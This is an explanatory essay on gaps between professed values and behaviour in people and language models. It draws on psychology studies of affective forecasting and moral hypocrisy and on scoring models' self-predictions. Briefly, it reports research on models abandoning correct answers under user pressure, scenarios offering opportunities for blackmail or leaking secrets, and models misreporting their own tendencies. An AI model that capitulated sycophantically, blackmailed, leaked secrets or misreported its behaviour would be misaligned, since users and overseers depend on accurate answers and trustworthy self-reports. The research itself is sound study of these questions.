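# Inaccurate self-models as a source of gaps between professed values and behaviour

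## What a value–behaviour gap is and where a self-model enters

A value–behaviour gap is a mismatch between the values a person or AI system professes and the choices they make. Psychologists have long studied these gaps in people, and researchers have more recently begun to measure them in language models. The familiar explanations are hypocrisy and weakness of will. A speaker may also sincerely profess a value based on an inaccurate picture of how they will feel or act when the moment comes.

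An accountant might say that honesty matters to her. A friend asks what she would do if a colleague were faking expense claims, and she answers at once that she would report him. Some months later she finds a colleague doing this and says nothing. She may have been lying to her friend, or she may have pictured the fraud but not the colleague, the awkward meeting, or the manager who likes him.

*To defy or not to defy* (2012) reports a laboratory experiment at the VU University in Amsterdam that came close to this case. The experimenter told 149 students about a sensory deprivation study that had left earlier participants panicking and hallucinating. He then asked each student to write an enthusiastic message recruiting fellow students for a repeat of the study, without mentioning the harms. The students could report him anonymously to a research committee using forms in the next room. Of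 the 149, 76.5% wrote the message and did not report him, 14.1% refused, and 9.4% reported him, though most of those who reported him also wrote the message. A separate group of 138 students read a detailed description of the set-up and said what they would do. Only 3.6% expected to obey, and 64.5% expected to report the experimenter.

### Endorsing, forecasting and describing

The accountant might say three things that are easily confused. "I value honesty" is an endorsement, "I will report fraud" is a forecast, and "I report fraud when I see it" is a description of what she already does. Her later behaviour can refute the forecast, and her record the description. The endorsement is harder to refute, since failing to report fraud once would not prove that she doesn't value honesty.

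The three can also differ without any mistake. Suppose she had said at lunch, "I value honesty, and I would probably keep quiet." Her conduct would still fall short of her professed value, but she would have made no error about herself. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes himself in roughly this position in *Self-Ignorance*. He says that he values family over work, but reports that he leaves for work early, comes home late and lets his mind wander during family holidays. His description of himself is unsparing and presumably correct, but his claim to value family more starts to look doubtful. In another example, by contrast, he sincerely says that people of lower social status deserve his respect, but doubts that he knows how respectfully he treats cashiers, students and secretaries. He suggests asking them when he is not around.

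A self-model is the picture that a person or a language model has of its own feelings, tendencies and likely choices. Self-descriptions and forecasts of one's own behaviour express it directly, while endorsements of a value depend on it more loosely. Someone who expected to abandon honesty at the first sign of trouble, for example, would usually hesitate to profess it or would add a qualification. A wrong forecast can therefore lead a person or model to profess a value more firmly than they would with a correct one.

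How much errors about oneself affect endorsements depends on what a value is. Schwitzgebel holds that people know their trivial preferences well, such as vanilla over chocolate, but know their central values poorly, because a central value shows in a broad pattern of actions and spontaneous reactions that the speaker has never surveyed. Someone who takes a value to be a considered judgement will disagree. On that view, the accountant knows what she values and is wrong only in her forecast of her own behaviour.

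### Sincere and false

Sincerity here means saying what one believes, so a sincere statement can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of a speaker who says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it. The speaker is not lying even if there are no such weapons. An insincere statement can also be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner invents a hiding place for his comrade to mislead the guards, and the comrade turns out to be there. The accountant's forecast at lunch turned out false, but that alone doesn't show whether she believed it.

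Believing one's own words is arguably not enough for sincerity, because a speaker can mislead by saying something true. In an example from the encyclopedia's supplement on *Belief and Assertion*, a speaker mentions that a blue Lincoln Continental was outside Mrs Jones's house last night so that the listener will infer an affair. *The Trouble with Being Sincere* (2020) lists rival accounts of sincerity, including one on which a speaker is insincere when he does not believe *that he believes* what he asserts.

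Schwitzgebel imagines Ralph, a professor who argues with conviction that men and women are equally intelligent but is more surprised by a good comment from a woman than from a man. If belief includes such reactions, Ralph only half believes what he says, and the simple definition of sincerity makes him only half sincere, although he is hiding nothing. On the rival account he is sincere, because he takes himself to believe it. This difficulty mostly disappears for statements about oneself, because they are already claims about the speaker. When the accountant says "I value honesty", she is sincere if she believes that she values honesty, even if her later conduct suggests otherwise.

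Here, self-ignorance means sincerely holding an inaccurate self-model, and misreporting means saying something about oneself that one's own information contradicts. Misreporting is broader than lying, which traditionally also requires an intention that the listener believe the falsehood. The broader term is useful for language models because we can ask whether a system has information that contradicts its report, even when it is unclear whether the system has intentions at all.

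### When self-ignorance explains a gap

Self-ignorance explains a value–behaviour gap only under three conditions:

1. The speaker is sincere.
2. The self-model is wrong about the matter in hand. (An accountant who overrates her singing voice has an inaccurate self-model that explains nothing about fraud.)
3. A correct self-model would have changed the profession or the conduct.

The third condition is the hardest to show because it concerns something that did not happen. Suppose someone had convinced the accountant, correctly, that she would keep quiet. She might have qualified what she said at lunch, or behaved differently when the time came, for instance by using an anonymous channel to avoid the confrontation. But she might also have gone on professing honesty and still kept quiet. In that case, fear of the confrontation silenced her, and her failure to foresee that fear did not cause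 the gap. The direct way to test this is to give some people an accurate self-model, withhold it from a comparable group, and compare what the two groups profess and do.

The Amsterdam result looks weaker when judged against these conditions. The survey respondents were probably sincere, though some may have wanted to look good. If the two groups were alike, at least 55 in every 100 students would have forecast a report and then not made one (64.5 minus 9.4), so the forecasts were badly wrong. But only 18.8% of the respondents thought that an average student at their university would obey. They misjudged other students as well as themselves, which suggests that part of the error came from misjudging the situation, including how hard it is to refuse a stern, formally dressed man in person. Nobody corrected anyone's self-model, so the experiment did not test the third condition.

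### Asking a language model about itself

A language model assigns probabilities to the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. Developers first train it on a large body of writing, then use human ratings and other feedback to adjust it to respond as a helpful assistant. To produce an answer, the model typically picks a fragment at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because it can continue almost any text, it will usually give a fluent reply when asked how often it would abandon a correct answer if a user insisted the answer was wrong. This process does not guarantee that the reply is based on information about that particular model. A plausible reply could come from the many descriptions of AI assistants in general in the training text.

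The random draws also mean that a model can act differently each time it faces the same situation, so researchers run the situation many times and count how often each action occurs. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had models answer 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 academic subjects, then had a simulated user insist on a different option. A model's rate for a subject is the share of its initially correct answers that it gave up. They also ran scenarios that offered an opportunity for blackmail or leaking secrets, 20 times per version. Rates like these, taken over many situations, measure a tendency rather than a single response.

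This is an advantage over research on people. The accountant comes across her colleague's fraud only once, and nobody can rerun that morning. Psychologists mostly have to compare groups, as the Amsterdam researchers did. An article in The Psychologist describes the same design for studying charitable giving, cooperation and voting, in which some people forecast what they will do and an equivalent group faces the real situation. Researchers use separate groups because someone who has just said they will give may do so to keep their word. But this means they can't compare any one person's forecast with that person's behaviour.

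Some studies measure the gap in language models without asking for a forecast. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) used 4,941 situations in which someone seeks advice. They asked models whether the advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, and then had the models write the advice. Another language model labelled the values in that advice. On 500 of the situations, four models answering without written reasoning scored between 0.44 and 0.48 for agreement between stated and expressed values. Perfect agreement scores 1, and random labels score about 0.3. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) had already reported a poor match for six models.

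A model can get a low score of this kind without contradicting its professed values, because Rakshit and colleagues count a value as neutral when the advice never mentions it. A model that endorses benevolence and then gives sensible practical advice without touching on it therefore loses marks. The test also compares endorsements with conduct but does not include the model's forecasts of its own behaviour, so it can reveal a gap without showing whether a faulty self-model contributed to it.

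### Scoring a self-prediction

A self-prediction is a forecast of one's own behaviour that a researcher can score against what one then does. Two scores matter most. The correlation between predicted and actual rates measures whether the predictor knows *where* it is more likely to act in a given way. It runs from +1, when predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the actual rates, through 0 to −1, when they run exactly backwards. Signed bias measures whether predictions are too high or too low on average. For C situations it is

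signed bias = (1/C) × Σ (predicted rate − actual rate).

For a harmful act, a negative value means that the predictor understates the harm.

To see how far the two can diverge, suppose a model commits a harmful act in 10% of runs in one situation, 40% in a second and 70% in a third.

| | Situation A | Situation B | Situation C | Correlation | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rate | 10% | 40% | 70% | | |
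| Low but well ordered | 0% | 30% | 60% | +1 | −10 points |
| Constant denial | 0% | 0% | 0% | none | −40 points |
| Reversed | 70% | 40% | 10% | −1 | 0 points |

The first predictor understates every rate by 10 points but still orders the situations correctly. Anyone who knew about the constant error could recover the true rates by adding 10 points. The second answers "never" each time. Its errors are −10, −40 and −70 points, which average −40, and its predictions don't rank the situations. Its correlation is undefined because the formula divides by the spread of the predictions, which is zero, but Blandfort and Pawar score such a predictor as 0. The third predictor's errors cancel out even though it ranks the situations in reverse order, so bias alone is not enough to judge a self-model.

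Constant denial occurs in practice. When Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, how often it would give up a correct answer under pressure, it answered 0% for every subject. People's self-assessments tend to look more like the first row, but with a less accurate ordering. *Unskilled and unaware* reports that exam-takers estimated their scores at 78.5 on average but earned 67.8. Their signed bias was +10.7 points, and the correlation was 0.49. (This correlation is calculated across people and measures whether those who expected higher scores also earned them, whereas a language model's is calculated across situations.) The Amsterdam forecasts have a signed bias of about −73 points for obeying, but no correlation can be calculated because there was only one situation to predict.

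Measured rates are uncertain. If a model's true rate is 40% and a researcher runs the situation 20 times, chance alone will typically move the measured rate by about 11 points in either direction, so even a perfect self-prediction would appear to miss. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate, for each model on each test, the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach despite this noise. They drop the cases where that ceiling falls below about 0.71, because a low score there could reflect either a lack of self-knowledge or behaviour too unsteady to predict.

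Neither score shows whether a wrong prediction was sincere. A model might answer "never" if it has no information about its own tendencies, or if it is misreporting them.

### Four competing explanations

On the self-ignorance view, the accountant believed her forecast but was wrong about how she would feel or act. On the misreporting view, she had good reason to expect that she would keep quiet but said otherwise. A third explanation is that she knew what she valued and failed to act on it. A fourth is that she had no stable value to report. This is close to what Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, calls an "in-between" case of believing, where it is not quite right to say either that someone has a belief or that they lack it.

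## The self-ignorance view: people misjudge what they will feel and so what they will do

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert and the economist George Loewenstein have done most to develop the self-ignorance explanation. On their view, people know how they feel at the moment but have no comparable access to how they tend to feel and act, so they fill in that part of their self-model with theories about themselves and imagination. When asked what they would do in a situation, they picture it, consider how it would make them feel, and predict their behaviour from that feeling. They don't notice that the picture leaves out much of what the real situation will contain, so they report their prediction sincerely.

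At lunch, the accountant imagines finding that her colleague has faked his expense claims, and she feels indignant, so she concludes that she would report him. When she finds real faked claims, she feels less indignation than she expected and more fear of the meeting that would follow. This explanation of her mistake requires both that she misjudged her feelings and that this is why she misjudged what she would do. Psychologists have much more evidence for the first claim than for the second.

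### Theories about oneself

The view began with Richard Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers judged which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. In other experiments, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation guessed much the same reasons that participants gave for their own behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on shared theories about why people do things.

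People can hold mistaken theories about feelings too. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) cites research in which North Americans vastly overestimated how often and how severely women feel distressed before menstruation. Such a theory can survive years of contrary experience because people remember past emotions so poorly.

Gilbert and colleagues also distinguish self-reports that psychologists can accept from those they can question. They see little basis for contradicting someone who candidly says how she feels right now. But if she says how she feels about rutabaga farmers, she is describing a lasting disposition, and she may get it wrong because only some of her beliefs about farmers come to mind. Professing a value is much more like describing a disposition than reporting a current feeling.

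### How people forecast a feeling

Affective forecasting means predicting one's own future feelings. Suppose someone wonders how she would feel a week after losing her job. She first imagines reading the dismissal letter and how she would react, then adjusts that reaction for the week that will have passed. She can go wrong at each step. She may imagine the wrong event, since "losing my job" could mean a mass lay-off or a personal humiliation. She may misjudge her first reaction. She may also adjust too little for the time that has passed, as people usually do.

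The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) illustrates these shortcuts with the question of how happy a person with incurable blindness is. Most of us don't know how that person feels, so we ask how we would feel if we were blind. We also tend to imagine the terrible event of becoming blind, rather than living with blindness, as the person may have done for decades.

A forecast of a feeling can be right in some respects and wrong in others. Wilson and Gilbert's review *Affective Forecasting* separates whether a feeling will be pleasant or unpleasant, which specific emotions it will involve, how strong it will be, and how long it will last. People nearly always predict correctly whether a feeling will be pleasant or unpleasant. For example, they know without trying both that a massage will be nicer than a beating. They are also fairly good at predicting which emotions they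 will feel, though less so in complicated social situations.

Most of the recorded errors are about how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last. Researchers call the tendency to overestimate these the *impact bias*. Gilbert and his co-authors first studied errors about duration, under the name "durability bias". The Happier Lives Institute lists one exception, future anhedonia, in which people expect an event to affect them less if it happens later than if it happens now.

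### Why forecasts overshoot

*Focalism* means thinking about one event and neglecting everything else that will be going on. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of football fans who imagine how they will feel after their team wins an important game, but forget the deadlines and other business that will occupy them afterwards. In an earlier experiment by Wilson and colleagues, fans overestimated how much a result would affect their happiness because they overestimated how much they would think about it. Fans who first described in detail how they would spend the following days made more moderate forecasts, but still overestimated the effect.

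*Immune neglect* means overlooking one's own ability to cope. People who suffer a setback quickly find ways to make it hurt less. They decide that the umpire was biased, or that the fiancé who left was never right for them. Gilbert and colleagues call these habits the "psychological immune system". People notice them in their friends but leave them out of forecasts of their own feelings. One reason may be that rationalising works badly when people know they are doing it. Immune neglect should inflate forecasts of misery but not of joy, since people don't normally try to reason themselves out of a good mood.

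Loewenstein's main contribution is the *hot–cold empathy gap*. A person is in a "hot" state when gripped by a strong drive or emotion, such as hunger, pain, craving or fear, and in a "cold" state otherwise. People in a cold state underestimate how much a hot state will change what they want and do. People in a hot state also misjudge how they will feel once it passes, as when someone sends an angry message and regrets it by the evening. Dunn, Brackett and colleagues, in *On Emotionally Intelligent Time Travel* (2007), likewise say that one of the main obstacles to an accurate forecast is the difference between a person's state when forecasting and her state when the event arrives.

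The impact bias and the empathy gap can produce opposite errors. The impact bias leads people to expect to feel more than they will, while the empathy gap leads people who are calm to expect fear to affect them less than it will. One person can make both errors about different emotions, as the accountant did when she overestimated her indignation and underestimated the power of her fear. But a theorist who can choose between the two afterwards can explain almost anything. If the accountant had surprised herself by reporting her colleague, the theorist could say that she had underestimated her anger. To test the view, researchers have to find out which emotions people forecast, which they then feel, and which of these affect what they do.

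### Break-ups, tenure and a lost election

Gilbert and colleagues tested how well people predict their feelings in six studies of more than a thousand people. Three of the studies concerned events in ordinary life. In the first, students at the University of Texas rated their general happiness from 1 to 7. Those who had never been through a romantic break-up predicted, on average, that they would rate themselves 3.89 two months after one. Students whose relationship had ended within the past two months rated themselves 5.42, no lower than those who had never had a break-up (5.27). Single students predicted the effect of finding a partner much more accurately. They expected 5.79, and students up to six months into a relationship gave 5.91.

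A break-up can be welcome to the person who starts it, so the second study used an event that almost no assistant professor wants, being denied tenure (a permanent university post). Current assistant professors predicted how happy they would be at various times after a favourable or unfavourable decision. Former assistant professors, who had received their decisions up to ten years earlier, rated how happy they actually were. The figures are averages on the same seven-point scale.

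| Tenure decision | Years since decision | Predicted happiness (33 people) | Actual happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied | 1–5 | 3.42 | 4.71 (7 people) |
| Denied | 6–10 | 4.97 | 5.23 (13 people) |
| Granted | 1–5 | 5.90 | 5.24 (25 people) |
| Granted | 6–10 | 5.65 | 5.82 (22 people) |

The professors overestimated how bad a refusal would feel and how good a success would feel during the first five years. Their forecasts for later years were about right. This study became the standard illustration of the impact bias, but its most striking comparison depends on data from only seven people. The two groups may also have differed from the start. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the professors who most dreaded a refusal may have worked hardest to avoid one, so those who were refused may have cared less about it.

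The third study avoided this problem by following the same people. Fifty-seven voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas predicted how happy they would be a month after their candidate won or lost. The researchers later reached 25 of them. Supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, had rated their happiness at 5.00 on election day and expected it to fall to 4.07. A month later it was 5.33. Supporters of the winner, George W. Bush, were about as happy as they had predicted.

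Richards's supporters also misjudged how they would evaluate Bush, which comes closer to a mistake about values than misjudging how they would feel. On election day, they rated his promise as a governor at 2.93 out of 7 and expected to give the same rating if he won. A month later they rated it at 3.60, although he had not yet taken office.

Across the three studies, the overestimation was moderate to large for bad events (an effect size of about 0.4, where 1 is the maximum) and close to zero for good ones. This difference fits immune neglect, which should affect only forecasts of bad feelings. It would also appear if people saw the losses as bigger events than the gains.

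### Testing for immune neglect

The remaining three studies were laboratory experiments in which an unpleasant event was either easy or hard to explain away. If people took their own coping into account, they would forecast less distress when the event was easy to explain away.

In the last experiment, 91 women applied for a $25 job giving opinions on products. Some learned that a single business student would choose, based on answers to questions with little bearing on the job. Others learned that three students would hear answers to relevant questions and would reject an applicant only if all three agreed. Every applicant then received a rejection letter. Half the applicants had predicted how they would feel, and on average they expected to be about two points less happy on a ten-point scale, whoever made the decision. Ten minutes after the letter, those rejected by the panel were 1.26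 points below their starting level, while those rejected by the single student were back at theirs. The second group could easily explain away the rejection, which seems to have helped them recover, but the forecasts had not allowed for this.

Making a forecast does not seem to have changed how the applicants felt, since the half who made no forecast felt much the same after the rejection.

In another experiment, women read a newspaper story about a baby who suffocated in a playpen, in which the babysitter and parents had either been careless or done everything right. Women who read only summaries expected both stories to raise their fear and worry by more than two points on a nine-point scale. Among those who read the full articles, the story with nobody to blame raised these feelings by 1.34 points, and the story with careless adults by only 0.12. The careless version also described a severely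 disabled child who had only a few years to live, so blame was not the only difference between the stories. In the third experiment, students received a disappointing personality assessment, which some believed came from a computer and others believed came from experienced clinicians. Students who thought well of themselves recovered more easily when they believed the assessment came from a computer, and they had not predicted this.

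These experiments provide good evidence that people overestimated their distress, but weaker evidence that immune neglect was the cause. If it was, having an excuse should affect what people feel more than what they predict. In the job and playpen experiments, the direct test of that difference was not statistically significant, and the authors relied on narrower comparisons planned in advance. The personality experiment gave somewhat clearer support, but two of its groups had only five people each.

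Gilbert and colleagues think it unlikely that participants were hiding how bad they felt. Some would have had to contradict their own written forecasts to save face, which is itself embarrassing, and participants were willing to admit distress in some conditions, such as after a rejection by the panel. It is harder to tell whether the forecasts were simple errors. Gilbert and colleagues allow that people may exaggerate future misery to motivate themselves, like a student who tells herself that failing algebra would ruin her life and then stays in to study. She seems to believe her forecast, at least for the evening, but believing it also helps her study.

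If overestimating future misery is useful, an accurate self-model could have drawbacks. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people who knew how easily they could get over a failure would try less hard to prevent it. The same could be true of guilt. If the accountant knew how soon she would feel comfortable with having kept quiet, she might find it easier to keep quiet.

### Does the wording of the question create the error?

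In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues argue that part of the impact bias comes from how researchers ask their questions. In a typical study, participants imagine an election result and predict how happy they will be "in general". Some time afterwards, the researcher asks how happy they are in general, without mentioning the election. Participants may take the first question to mean "How happy will you feel *about the result*?" but answer the second about their overall happiness.

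People's day-to-day emotions can differ greatly from what they feel when asked about a particular event. In one study, participants kept electronic diaries before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Their day-to-day emotions were no different a few months after the attacks than before, but they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger when the researchers asked about the attacks themselves.

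To test the objection, Levine and colleagues had 394 students predict, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy they would be after the 2008 US presidential election. For an Obama victory, students who preferred Barack Obama predicted about 7.5, and those who preferred John McCain about 3. They gave nearly the same answers whether the question was about their happiness in general or about the result. One to three days after Obama won, students who rated their happiness in general showed the usual bias. McCain's supporters in particular were far happier than they had predicted, by 1.44 standard deviations. Among students who rated their happiness about the result, McCain's supporters had predicted accurately, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had expected.

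The correlation between prediction and experience was 0.89 for happiness about the result and 0.30 for happiness in general. The higher figure slightly overstates the students' accuracy because it combines both camps, so a student could contribute to it just by knowing which side she was on. But the students did not overestimate how strongly they would feel, and that finding does not depend on the correlation.

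In a second study, researchers asked people how they had understood the question. Among 99 students who predicted their happiness in general after their candidate's victory, 75% said they had taken it to be about moments when the result came to mind. When the researchers offered a different pair of interpretations, 81% chose the one about the election. Students who had read the question this way predicted about 0.7 points more happiness than those who had read it as intended.

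In a third study, about 180 students predicted their feelings after an exam. Some first answered two extra questions, about how happy they would be with the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. This made their forecasts of general happiness less extreme. They predicted 7.38 for a grade better than expected, compared with 8.44 among the other students, and 5.14 for a disappointing grade, compared with 4.33. Levine and colleagues conclude that the extra questions clarified what "in general" meant. But asking students whether a grade will affect their overall mood may also remind them that other things affect it, which would reduce focalism.

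Gilbert and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection in 1998. They had asked forecasters to predict their general happiness, not their feelings when someone brought up the event. The researchers considered it a real mistake about the future, and an example of focalism, if forecasters did not realise how seldom they would think about the event. In the laboratory experiments, they had also measured feelings only minutes after the event, when nobody could have forgotten it.

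Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), objecting mainly to the meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) that Levine's team had published with its new experiments. They argued that it left out many studies that contradicted its conclusion, classified studies badly, combined conditions designed to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results. Levine's team responded that, after they made the recommended exclusions and corrections, forecasts were still more accurate when people reported their feelings about the event, or reported them immediately after it, than when they reported their general feelings after a delay.

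Later evidence mostly supports this kind of division. People predicted with high accuracy how they would feel about the September 11 attacks one, two and seven years ahead. In studies of exam grades and the 2016 US presidential election, people predicted the strength of their emotions about the event more accurately than how often they would feel them or their overall mood. Neither side denies that people overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness. They disagree about how much of the measured error comes from the question people are asked, and about whether people also overestimate their feelings about the event itself.

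That disagreement matters because the self-ignorance view can explain conduct only if people misjudge their feelings during the event, which is when Levine and colleagues find them most accurate. The accountant decides what to do with the faked claims in front of her, when she can hardly be thinking of anything else. Misjudging her general happiness a month later would not explain why she kept quiet that morning. The job experiment provides some evidence against Levine and colleagues' finding. Applicants expected to be about 2.1 points less happy immediately after a rejection, but were at most 0.7 points less happy.

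### From feelings to conduct

Two experiments compared both feelings and conduct with what people had expected. In *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment* (2001), Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance first asked 197 young women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked three sexist questions, including whether women should wear bras to work. 62% said they would challenge him, by asking why he wanted to know or telling him the question was inappropriate, and 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one question. Many expected to be angry, and very few expected to be afraid.

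The researchers then advertised a research assistant job and interviewed 50 women who believed the job was real. The interviewer asked half of them the same sexist questions and the other half questions that were only odd, such as whether people found them morbid. All 25 women who were asked the sexist questions answered every one. Those who objected did so politely, mostly by asking why he had asked. Women in this group also felt fear much more often than the women in the first study had predicted.

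These women expected the wrong emotion, rather than just overestimating the strength of a feeling, so the result fits Loewenstein's empathy gap better than the impact bias. The contrast is persuasive because we would expect fear to produce this kind of politeness. But only the women in the real interview had a job at stake, and they may have kept quiet because they wanted it, whether or not they were afraid. Woodzicka and LaFrance did not vary the women's fear while keeping the stakes the same, so they could not separate these explanations.

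Kerry Kawakami, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues (2009), in *Mispredicting Affective and Behavioral Responses to Racism*, studied witnesses to a racist remark. A participant waited in a room with a black student and a white student, both actors. The black student lightly bumped the white student's knee on the way out, and sometimes the white student then made a racist comment about him. HealthDay's *Many turn blind eye to racism* quotes Kawakami as saying that the comments ranged from moderate to one of the strongest anti-black slurs in English. When the black student came back, the participant chose one of the two as a partner for a word puzzle. Other people read about these events or watched them on video, and predicted how they would feel and whom they would choose.

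According to Begley, in *I hate it when black people do that*, the people making predictions expected to be about twice as upset as the witnesses were, as the impact bias would predict. Only 10% or 20% of them expected to choose the white student, but about 60% of the witnesses did. Dunn suggested that witnesses may limit their distress by treating the comment as a joke or harmless. If so, this coping, which people leave out of their forecasts, may also make it easier to work with someone they would have expected to shun.

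Choosing a puzzle partner is a mild test of how someone responds to racism, and National Geographic's *People overestimate their reactions to racism* notes that nobody asked the witnesses to confront the speaker. But this makes the result more telling, because a witness could have avoided him at almost no risk, unlike a woman who might have lost a job. A later review of similar research, *Confronting intergroup bias* (Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino, 2019), reports that people often overestimate how much acts of prejudice will affect them.

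### Did the mistaken feeling cause the mistaken forecast of conduct?

Neither experiment showed that misjudging their feelings caused people to misjudge their conduct. In both, people were wrong about each, and the direction of the first error could explain the second. Kawakami and colleagues made the causal claim tentatively, writing in the passage Begley quotes that people "may" wrongly expect to reject a racist "in part" because they overestimate their distress.

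Both experiments, like the Amsterdam one, used separate groups, so Kawakami and colleagues could not check whether the people who most overestimated their distress were also the most wrong about which partner they would choose.

The two errors could also occur together because people derive both from the same belief about themselves. Kawakami told YFile, York University's news site, that people do not think of themselves as prejudiced, and that they predict both distress and action. Someone who sees herself this way could make each prediction separately: "I'm not a racist, so I would be upset" and "I'm not a racist, so I would avoid him". She would still be sincere and her self-model would still be wrong, so the self-ignorance explanation would still apply. But researchers who corrected her forecast of her feelings could not expect her forecast of her conduct to improve as a result.

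Differences between people might help to show whether mistaken forecasts of feelings cause mistaken forecasts of conduct. Dunn, Brackett and colleagues asked 84 Yale students to predict their feelings after the 2004 presidential election and after getting back a term paper. Students who made larger errors about one event tended to make larger errors about the other, though the correlation was modest (0.28). Those who scored higher on a test of understanding how emotions can be managed made smaller errors. Students' own ratings of their emotional skills did not predict their accuracy, so they seem to have had little idea how good they were at forecasting. If errors about feelings do cause errors about conduct, students with high test scores should also be better at predicting what they will do. Dunn and colleagues did not test this, because they measured only feelings.

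The best causal evidence comes from experiments that change a person's emotional state before asking for a forecast. In *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions*, Leaf Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2012) asked people whether they would give an embarrassing public performance for money. People were more willing when the performance was hypothetical or some way off than when they were about to give it. Making people afraid beforehand by unrelated means reduced their willingness to give a distant performance, while aerobic exercise, which lowers anxiety, increased it. Because the researchers chose who became afraid, these results show that a person's present emotional state can affect her forecast of her own conduct, in the direction that the empathy gap implies. This makes it more plausible that people mispredict their conduct because they mispredict their feelings, but it does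 not show that overestimated distress produced the forecasts in Kawakami's experiment.

Performing in front of strangers involves embarrassment but usually no moral value. When a moral value is at stake, emotion does not necessarily make people behave worse than they expect. Teper and colleagues found that people cheated less than had been forecast, and linked this to stronger emotion at the moment of choice. However, FeldmanHall and colleagues found that people harmed others for money more readily when the harm was real than when it was hypothetical.

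## The insincerity view: the speaker knows better and says otherwise

On the insincerity view, many people who profess a value have a fair idea of how they will act, but say something else to look good. The people who told Kawakami's team that they would shun a racist may not have believed it, and may have said so only because a decent person is supposed to. Perhaps the accountant, when her friend asked, remembered two earlier occasions when she had let a colleague's misconduct pass, but said she would report the fraud because saying so was easy and would make her friend think well of her.

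The insincerity view requires few psychological assumptions. The accountant has had forty years to notice that she avoids confrontations, and it would be odd if she never had. The view also explains why people's inaccurate descriptions of themselves are so often flattering. If people were merely ignorant of themselves, they should underrate their own decency about as often as they overrate it, unless something in how they predict their own behaviour biases them in one direction.

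### Impression management

Impression management means controlling what other people see in order to be thought well of. In surveys it contributes to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Edwards introduced the idea in the 1950s to describe how the desirability of a trait affects how likely people are to claim it. Researchers measure the bias with statements such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Hardly anyone can truthfully agree with many such statements, so a person who agrees with nearly all of them is probably describing herself too favourably. But researchers cannot tell from the score whether she is trying to impress them or believes her own answers.

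Conscious impression management requires an audience, so the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues studied whether people act fairly when they are alone.

### The coin

Sie (2015), in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, describes the experiments in detail. The experimenter told a participant that the study was about rewards and task performance. She had to divide two tasks between herself and another participant, whom she would never meet. One task was easy and could earn a raffle ticket for a $30 prize, while the other was dull and earned nothing. She chose alone behind a closed door, and the other participant would not know that anyone had made a choice.

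*In a Very Different Voice* reports that in the simplest version of its experiment, 16 of 20 people took the better task, and only one person said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do.

The experimenters then gave participants a coin they could flip if they wished, and told them that earlier participants had thought it fairest to give each person an equal chance. Ten of the 20 participants flipped it. Nine of those ten took the better task, as did nine of the ten who didn't flip. A fair coin would favour the person flipping it at least nine times out of ten in only about 1% of such experiments, so some of those who flipped almost certainly ignored the result or fudged it.

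Participants also rated the morality of their choice from 1 to 9.

| Version | What the participant did | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| No coin | Took the dull task | 8.4 |
| No coin | Took the better task | 4.4 |
| Plain coin | Flipped, then took the better task | 7.11 |
| Plain coin | Took the better task without flipping | 3.56 |
| Labelled coin | Flipped, cheated and took the better task | 5.56 |
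| Labelled coin | Took the better task without flipping | 3.89 |

The rating of 7.11 includes people who won the flip honestly and had good reason to rate themselves highly. Batson, Thompson and Chen, in *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives*, therefore looked at the cheats separately. They labelled the sides of the coin with who would get the better task, so nobody could forget which side meant what, and secretly watched the participants. The cheats still rated themselves higher than the people who had simply taken the better task did. But their average was only a little above the middle of the scale, so they don't seem to have been fully convinced.

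Batson bases his interpretation on how strange this behaviour is. Someone who cared only about the raffle ticket would have had no reason to flip a coin in an empty room, and someone who wanted to be fair would have accepted the result. Flipping the coin and then overriding it makes sense for a person who wants to appear fair without risking the dull task. Batson calls this motive *moral hypocrisy* and contrasts it with *moral integrity*, the motive to actually be moral. *Moral masquerades* (Batson, 2008) reports considerable evidence of moral hypocrisy and little of moral integrity.

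Two variations support him. When participants could let the experimenter assign the tasks, they accepted the assignment more often if it gave them the better task. When they learned that the other participant would hear how the tasks had been divided, more of them flipped the coin (80%), but they still got the better task about as often as before.

### The mirror

The researchers also had participants choose in a room with a mirror on the wall. Work in the 1970s had found that people cheat less in front of a mirror, apparently because it makes them more aware of themselves. In Batson's experiment, the people who flipped the coin no longer got the better task more often than chance would predict. Among those who did not flip it, the share taking the better task fell to 62%.

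If the participants had been knowingly staging fairness for the experimenter, a mirror should have made little difference, because it does not add an audience. In *Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) considered whether people had fooled themselves by misperceiving what they did as moral or by avoiding any comparison with their standards. The experiments favoured the second explanation, which fits the mirror's effect if seeing oneself forces the comparison.

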